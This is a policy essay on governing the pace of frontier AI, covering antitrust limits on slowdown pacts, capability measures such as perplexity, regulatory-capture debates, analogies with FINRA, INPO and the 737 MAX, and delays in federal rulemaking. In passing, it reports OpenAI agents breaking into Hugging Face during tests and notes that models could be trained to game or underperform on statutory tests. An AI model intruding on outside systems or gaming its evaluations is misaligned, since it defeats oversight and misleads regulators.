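The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal for competitors to agree to restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If two carmakers agreed to delay better engines, their customers could sue. An agreement to delay better AI models looks similar, even if the companies' reason is safety. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate talks about such an agreement, or at least make them possible, while Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust waiver.

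Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several executives liked the same idea.

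AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests another way to structure safety talks. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For example, the Justice Department can review a joint project in advance and tell the companies whether it expects to sue.

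How much relief developers need depends on what they want to discuss. Congress has already protected companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, and a warning about a hacking technique reveals little to competitors about anyone's business plans. Khan notes that this precedent offers much less support for sharing evaluation methods and lessons about releases, which OpenAI's blueprint also proposed to protect. An agreement on release dates is riskier still, because it could let companies stop competing even if it also prevented a reckless launch.

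A narrow exemption could reduce that danger. Congress could require a federal official to attend the talks, forbid discussion of prices or customers, publish what the companies agree to, and have the exemption expire after a year or two. Companies that mainly want safety should find most of these conditions tolerable. If the companies insist on private talks and permanent immunity, the cartel explanation becomes more plausible.

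On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word (or part of a word) in a passage of N words, then

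perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower numbers are better.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He expected the measure to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A developer that had reached the limit could use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

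Kaplan's objection is technical, but the choice of measure also has commercial consequences. A limit on perplexity would most restrict the company that relies most on text prediction, while a limit on task success would restrict its rivals. Companies are therefore poor judges of which measure to use, even when they argue in good faith. Somebody would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. If developers decided this among themselves, each would be judging rivals that would later judge it.

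The earlier proposals would have required less of their authors than of some other developers:

| Proposal | What its author already did | Who would have to change most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Published a safety framework and let CAISI test its models | Developers with no announced CAISI agreement in June, such as Meta |
| Amodei's June plan | Published a safety framework and had outsiders test its models | Developers of open models, who can't recall a model after release |
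| Hassabis's standards body | Published technical details of its models and watermarked AI-generated images | Open and foreign developers whose models score well on the benchmarks |
| A joint slowdown | Competed at or near the front | Developers trying to catch up, if the agreement covered them |

Most of these plans appear to put companies that release open models at a disadvantage. The leading closed developers might favor such plans to hold back cheap competitors, but they might also favor them if they cared only about safety, because a dangerous open model is harder to control than a dangerous closed one.

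### The dispute over motive

Commentators on the left and right distrust these proposals. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business has no need to capture regulations it created. This is a fair point if capture means, as it usually does, that an industry corrupts something that began as a public project. But under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry can also capture a law while Congress is writing it.

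The conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes the most detailed case in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He notes that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but never mentions product liability. He argues that a large company can easily pay for an audit, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He also quotes Sacks, who accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel" and said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff.

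Erickson usefully compares audits with liability because he considers what a company leaves out, though an essay about slowing down needn't cover every policy. His objection to audits, like other arguments about compliance costs, is weak against laws that exempt small companies. Much of the rest of his column concerns who funds AI safety groups. That funding is a good reason to want evaluators without ties to Anthropic, but donors could have funded both the company and the groups because they feared AI.

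A company might also ask for rules because it really fears the technology. Critics often reply that a frightened company would stop building it. But suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three extra months testing a model. If both do, each earns $8 billion. If only one does, it earns $4 billion while the other takes its customers and earns $10 billion. If neither does, accidents and lawsuits leave each with $5 billion.

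Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. But each earns $8 billion if both test and $5 billion if neither does, so both should welcome a law that makes everyone test. A company in this position would ask for the law and still refuse to test alone, so its refusal would not show that the request was insincere.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts part of this argument. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asks why the industry should police itself at all. This objection is harder to answer than the charge of hypocrisy because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

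A cartel would have little commercial reason to want a slowdown that left out competitors. Erickson estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If the leaders worked at half speed for eight months, they would make four months of progress while Meta made eight, and Meta would catch up. The leaders would gain commercially only if a law or the government held Meta back too. If they slow down noticeably before that happens, that would be strong evidence that they are worried about more than market share.

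The other burdens a company is willing to accept would also help to distinguish its motives. A company that fears the technology should accept an auditor it didn't choose, liability for harm it causes, and rules that apply to its unreleased models. One that mainly wants protection from competitors should care more about licences and thresholds that burden them. One that wants to escape state law should focus on preemption. A company risks little by endorsing a burdensome provision in an essay, especially if the provision is unlikely to pass. Lobbying for it once it is in a bill with enough votes would be much stronger evidence of the company's motives.

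By these tests the record is mixed. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, which applied to it, without getting federal preemption in return, but its October draft fell short of its June essay. OpenAI's blueprint named New York's RAISE Act as part of the foundation for federal law. In the same month, a political network partly funded by OpenAI's president was trying to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress. A company can disagree with its president, but the conflict leaves some doubt about which position OpenAI's lobbyists would defend in a negotiation.

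A company can also support regulation both on principle and for profit, which makes it both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms. Congress can decide for itself who is covered, who picks the evaluator and who can stop a release, even though it can't know executives' motives.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine them or expel them from the industry. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't escape a strict ruling by resigning.

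The AI standards body planned for early 2027 would differ most on this point, since no law would require anyone to join or stay. Its funding would also be more fragile. If five developers shared a budget of $500 million equally, any one of them could remove a fifth of it by leaving. FINRA has so many members that few could threaten its budget this way. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that companies commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. They would also keep industry money out of the process that defines "safe". They compare companies paying their own evaluators to the credit-rating system that lost public trust in 2008.

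FINRA has a reputation for leniency, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn reports that its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has objected to how easily brokers could get customer complaints erased from their public records.

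An older scandal is especially relevant to the request for antitrust relief because it involved a body run by competitors that was bad at noticing when they stopped competing. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted certain prices for popular shares, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' self-regulator, the forerunner of FINRA, had failed to deal with this. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured the self-regulator, which had to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

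In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington limited what an industry self-regulator like FINRA can do by itself. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. The court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation would then be using government power without government supervision. The court did not abolish FINRA or decide every constitutional question Alpine had raised.

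If Congress let a private AI body keep models off the market, a developer could make the same argument as Alpine. Officials would probably need the power to review each refusal before it took effect, and they would need enough expertise to do more than approve it. The SEC has that expertise for brokers but knows very little about pathogens. FINRA doesn't offer a precedent for testing new products, which would be the AI body's main job, because it has little to do with approving new investment products, as The Next Web points out.

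### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. Usually every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant and grades it. The report is confidential, but the grades reach the other companies' chief executives.

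The political scientist Joseph Rees explained why this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every company knew that one more serious accident could close the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Executives were embarrassed to get poor grades in front of their peers. Most of the companies were also local monopolies, so they could share what they knew about pumps and valves without losing customers. The industry's insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

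Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident.

Peer pressure had limits even here. INPO complained privately for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, to little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put heavy pressure on the owner, whose top executives left the following year. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to its thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion.

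AI developers share only some of the conditions that helped INPO. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But they compete for the same customers, and the details of how their models work are among their most valuable secrets. A smaller accident at one developer could even help its rivals. The nuclear companies also formed INPO just after a reactor had melted down, when their industry's survival was plainly in doubt.

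### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has relied for decades on manufacturers' own engineers to check parts of new aircraft, because it can't afford to employ enough specialists. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, but under a system it adopted in 2005, Boeing selected and managed its own. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

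Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't understand the change. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

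As the project went on, the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of the plane's 87 to 79, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA depended on the company for their salaries and promotions, and Boeing was in a hurry to catch up with Airbus. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of these employees reported possible undue pressure.

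Amodei's analogy with the FAA therefore offers evidence both for and against relying on a similar regulator for AI. American air travel is extremely safe, but the FAA had full legal power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate and didn't use it, because it depended on Boeing to tell it what needed checking. An AI regulator that could block any model would have the same problem if the developer decided which capabilities and safeguards the regulator's testers examined.

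The crisis also cost Boeing more than $20 billion, which is evidence against relying on liability alone. Presumably everyone at the company knew that a crash would be hugely expensive, but the people making decisions about MCAS evidently didn't expect one. Liability only deters a company from taking risks it recognises, so a developer that is too optimistic about its own model needs someone else to check it.

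Outside evaluators based at Anthropic would have one advantage over the Boeing engineers who act for the FAA, because Anthropic wouldn't decide their promotions. In 2020, Congress tried to give the Boeing engineers more independence by requiring the FAA to approve each of them individually and making it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with their work. Evaluators at an AI company would need similar protection, and a public official they could report problems to directly.

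That official would need the power to act on the report, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, and enough knowledge to understand it, which the FAA lacked with MCAS. CAISI has some of the knowledge but no such power, and it has had trouble even keeping a director. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned from the job in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic.

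## Whether Congress and agencies can keep pace with the technology

A regulator with the knowledge and power to stop a dangerous model could still act too late, because technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, and Marchant and Allenby's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* has the term as its subtitle. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) credits Larry Downes with the best statement of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

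In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to keep pace with a technology by legislating earlier. While a technology is new, rules could easily change its course, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is hard. In 2019, a law that let officials inspect language models would have inconvenienced a handful of laboratories, but few legislators could have said what the officials should look for.

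*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's sequence, in which regulators know too little about a technology early on and struggle to control it later. Frontier AI fits that view because officials face both problems at once. The economy already depends on current models, which makes them hard to control, and officials know little about what the next ones will do.

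### How long federal rules take

Congress usually leaves the details of a statute to an agency. Besides taking public comments, the agency usually has to send an important rule to the White House for review, both as a draft and in its final form. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) timed 16 rules from start to finish. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the White House did not review, averaged just over a year, while those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven. Some officials said that rules on new or complex subjects usually take longer, which suggests that AI rules would be slow, but that a deadline in the statute can speed them up.

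Sixteen rules are too few to represent the whole government, and later counts vary. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days from first official notice to publication. Almost half took less than a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. Part of the gap arises because a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. Cato, which wants less regulation, and Public Citizen, which wants more, each use the measure that supports their case.

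Agencies can write rules quickly when a president wants them to. By the end of 2012, the Obama administration had finished 61 major rules under two 2010 laws, the Dodd-Frank banking reforms and the Affordable Care Act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration finished only four major rules in the whole decade, which took an average of ten years each. Cato attributes this to caution, because the agency expects industry to fight nearly everything it proposes. An industry may therefore slow rules down just by having a reputation for fighting them.

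The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is discouraging. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The law gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed the final rule's deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still at the White House on November 10, 2026, more than four and a half years after the law passed. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less burden, so industry pressure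 may have caused some of the delay. But they also asked CISA to align the rule with other federal reporting rules, a sensible request that takes time to meet.

Once an agency publishes a rule, companies can sue. In the year to September 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington took a median of 17.1 months to decide agency cases on the merits, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*. The national median was 13.7 months. U.S. Courts' newer *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives the Washington court a median of 10.9 months in the year to June 2026, but that figure covers appeals of every kind.

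In an emergency, an agency with good cause can issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. GAO counted 55 rules that agencies expedited in response to COVID-19. A court can strike down a rule issued this way if it finds the agency's justification insufficient.

### A law passed in mid-2027

AI developers work on a much shorter schedule. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which is about how long the median rule takes, according to Cato.

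Suppose the president signs a frontier AI law on July 1, 2027. The law gives an agency 180 days to write the rules, and a developer sues the day they come out. Anthropic's pace in 2026 offers a way to estimate how many models would appear in the meantime. The company announced Mythos in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, replacing its most capable model every three and a half months on average.

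| Assumption | Rules finished | Full effect | New model generations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency meets its deadline and the court leaves the rules in force | December 28, 2027 | December 28, 2027 | 1 |
| The agency meets its deadline, but the court suspends the rules for 17.1 months | December 28, 2027 | May 31, 2029 | 6 |
| The agency takes Cato's median of 401 days, and the court suspends the rules | August 5, 2028 | January 2030 | 8 |
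| The agency takes GAO's average of four years, and the court suspends the rules | July 1, 2031 | December 2032 | 18 |

With one court challenge, a law with a fast schedule could take full effect on May 31, 2029, six generations after the models its drafters had in mind. Seventeen of those 23 months depend on whether the court suspends the rules. To get a suspension, a company normally has to show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Drafting the statute carefully could therefore save more time than setting a shorter deadline.

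The 180-day deadline is also optimistic. Crews (2025) finds in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2025* that a White House review tends to take about two and a half months. Two reviews would use up five of the six months and leave about four weeks to draft the rule, take comments and answer them. Congress could solve this by exempting the first set of rules from review or by letting the agency issue them before it takes comments. Either choice would remove a safeguard that Moss and Carpenter credit with keeping capture weak.

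### Harms that wait for adoption and harms that don't

Counting model generations may exaggerate the problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Six more generations could be released before it finishes. On this view, officials have longer to respond than benchmark scores suggest.

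The argument is convincing for effects that depend on wide use, such as job losses or unfair lending decisions. It is much less reassuring about harms that need only one user, or none. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any customer could adopt them. Someone who steals a model's weights could also misuse them before organisations such as hospitals have reorganised to use the technology.

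Kapoor and colleagues still urge institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience also helps with the pacing problem, because a water company that fixes flaws in its software is safer from attacks using the next model as well as the current one. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could make the calendar in the table look slow.

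### Which provisions age

Compute thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ operations, become outdated quickly. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. By mid-2029, a developer could match a 2027 model trained at the threshold with a ninth as many operations, about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the law wouldn't apply if its developer had trained nothing larger. Only Congress could fix this, because officials could not lower the bill's thresholds.

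Tests named in a statute have the same weakness. If in October 2025 Congress had defined an exceptional agent as one that scored 20 percent on the Remote Labor Index, the threshold would have been eight times the best score at the time. A model passed it within 13 months. Developers could also train their models to do well, or badly, on any such test.

Legal duties last much longer when they don't depend on how the technology works. Developers could be required to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, let officials examine unreleased models, and take reasonable care against severe harm, and these duties would still make sense if training methods changed. The Federal Trade Commission still uses its 1914 statute against online companies because the law covers unfair and deceptive practices without naming any product.

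Such duties can last because they are vague, but the vagueness also means a company can't be sure what reasonable care requires until a court or an agency tells it, and by then it may have already released the model. Legislators have argued for years over this problem in the Kids Online Safety Act.

A durable duty can also be delayed if an agency must define its terms first, as the federal cyberattack law shows. California's frontier AI law sets its 15-day reporting deadline in the statute, and it took effect about three months after the governor signed it. California had an easier task because its law covers a few very large developers, while the cyberattack law covers thousands of organisations of every size. But a federal AI law would also cover only a few very large developers, so Congress could write the main duties into the statute and leave only the finer points to an agency.

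### Expertise in Congress and at CAISI

To write such a text, Congress needs people who understand the technology. It once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which dated from 1974 and gave legislators independent analysis of subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests (Moran 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*). Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, closed the office in 1995. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies now together employ about 357 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

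Moran works for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, and he calls the office "a resounding success". The office's critics at the time complained that its studies often arrived too late to be useful. Such delays would be a bigger problem with AI than they were with acid rain. GAO has also since built its own technology assessment team. Still, a legislator who wants to check a developer's claim has fewer independent people to consult than the developer has representatives to send to Congress.

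CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a small budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million for 2026. That year's budget for CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also included $663 million for projects selected by members of Congress, about 60 times as much. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's resources at about $15 million because it includes a share of a temporary loan. Meta spent far more than either amount on lobbying in 2025.

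The institute estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The estimate comes from advocates of a bigger CAISI and depends on their reading of a loosely worded plan. The administration seems to partly agree, since it requested $28 million for 2027.

Pay also limits hiring. The top of the normal federal scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. The institute estimates a cost of about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing and hired no contractors. Special hiring powers let NIST pay some senior researchers more, but a larger budget wouldn't by itself close the pay gap with industry.

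CAISI has also lost stability and some independence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it still had no permanent leader in November, nearly four months after its director resigned, and had stopped publishing its research. It did issue draft guidance that month. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Staff who answer to the White House may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president or a company he favours.

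CAISI has no statute of its own to protect it from being shut down. The Department of Homeland Security set up a board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, and a new administration dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

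### How delay and dependence reinforce each other

Suppose CAISI has to recommend a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Its small team would need nine months to build one, so it accepts a finished test that a developer offers for free, and that test becomes the federal standard. The test mostly covers dangers that the developer has already dealt with, so new models keep passing. The risk then looks small, Congress sees little reason to fund more staff, and CAISI has to borrow the next test too.

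Even if everyone in this example acted in good faith, the government could not tell whether the developer's test was the best available, and the standard would suit the company that supplied it. The Institute for Progress describes a similar problem with policymakers' briefings, which it says are infrequent and "sanitized" because the government has too few experts to ask for more.

Delay gives companies other advantages. While a rule is pending, their own safety frameworks become normal practice, and officials may hesitate to require anything very different. Longer drafting also means more meetings, which companies can more easily afford to attend than small charities can.

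None of this shows that AI companies caused the government's shortage of expertise, even if they can benefit from it. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has lobbied to keep CAISI underfunded, and OpenAI's blueprint relies on a better-equipped CAISI. Congress closed its technology office long before any of today's AI companies existed.

### Stretching old statutes after *Loper Bright*

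Agencies have often dealt with new technology by reinterpreting old laws. The Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

The dispute began when a federal agency required herring boats to carry observers and pay their wages. The statute let the agency put observers on board but didn't clearly require herring boats to pay them. An agency that used an old law to make AI developers host and pay for outside evaluators would face almost the same argument, and it could no longer win just by showing that its reading of the law was reasonable.

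Judges may still defer to an agency on technical facts, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. To make a new AI law hold up in court, Congress can therefore either write detailed requirements, which will become outdated, or explicitly delegate decisions, for example by letting an official define which models are dangerous. Delegation keeps the law current, but companies then need to persuade only one official.

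*Loper Bright* may restrain export controls less than other agency action. The Court based that ruling on the ordinary provisions for court review of agency action, and Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from those provisions. An administration that wants to act quickly therefore has a reason to use export law instead of statutes that fit AI better. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules.

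### What the remedies would cost

Scholars who study the pacing problem often recommend adaptive regulation, in which officials review rules on a schedule and update them as they learn more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) proposes making this the default for emerging technologies. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) contrasts this approach with "one-and-done" provisions and acknowledges its risks. For AI, the simplest version is a compute threshold that an agency can raise or lower.

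Each review would also be a new opportunity to lobby. If every update needed a full rulemaking, and each took Cato's median of 401 days, an annual review wouldn't finish before the next one was due. Congress could instead write the updates into the law in advance, so that stricter duties begin automatically when a model reaches a stated ability. This leaves officials with less to bargain over. However, somebody has to measure the ability, and the chosen measure will become outdated like any other named test.

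Sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it, limit how long bad rules last. Lawfare published an argument for putting time limits on technology laws, on the grounds that legislators act hastily and can't predict the future. The longer a law's rules are delayed, however, the less time they have in force before it expires. If a law signed in July 2027 expired after three years, and a lawsuit held up its rules until May 31, 2029, the rules would be in force for only 13 months. Companies that disliked them would then only need to block a renewal, which is usually easier than winning a repeal. A longer term, counted from the day the rules take effect, would avoid most of this problem.

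Evaluators inside the companies would shorten the delay in getting information because they could see a model during training. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on Congress to require such evaluators immediately, along with a government safety review. The evaluators would still need an agency able to understand their warnings.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency. Congress could let it pay staff more than the normal federal scale, as the SEC and some other financial regulators do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, so an AI agency created in July 2027 might open in mid-2028 and would then have to start writing rules. A president could dismiss its leaders for publishing an unwelcome finding, since the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

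Baird mainly proposes a bipartisan commission that would first report within six months. It would consider what the government should do, what developers owe the public, how to share information, and which agreements to seek abroad. She points out that a private task force on intelligence sharing produced a blueprint within six months of starting work in 2002, and that much of it later became law. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a less encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 2018, and it delivered its final report in March 2021. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

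Baird would include AI developers on the commission, which is reasonable given what they know. Including them would also let them influence the government's view of the problem before it had its own staff to check theirs. A commission also gives Congress an excuse to wait. If the commission started work in January 2027, its first report would come in July, the same month the president signs the law in the optimistic timeline above.

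Liability law does not require lawmakers to predict how AI will develop. Courts judge whether a company took reasonable care given what people knew at the time, so the standard rises as knowledge improves. Juries are also harder to lobby than a single agency. But courts act only after someone has suffered harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer can pay. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model caused the harm, especially if the developer holds the records. A right to inspect those records would make liability work better, and it is one of the provisions least likely to become outdated.

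Most of the faster remedies would let officials do favours as quickly as they respond to dangers. An official who can move a threshold, skip the comment period or suspend a model without a hearing can respond to a new danger within days, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June 2026. The slow steps in rulemaking are partly there to make favours visible, because they force an agency to publish its reasons and let opponents answer them.

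Congress can limit this danger by letting regulators act quickly without making their decisions permanent, as the FRONTIER Act does with emergency orders that take effect immediately but soon expire. Congress could also give regulators access to information before giving them control over releases. An official who must publish her findings has much less to offer a developer than one who can decide in private whether its launch goes ahead.
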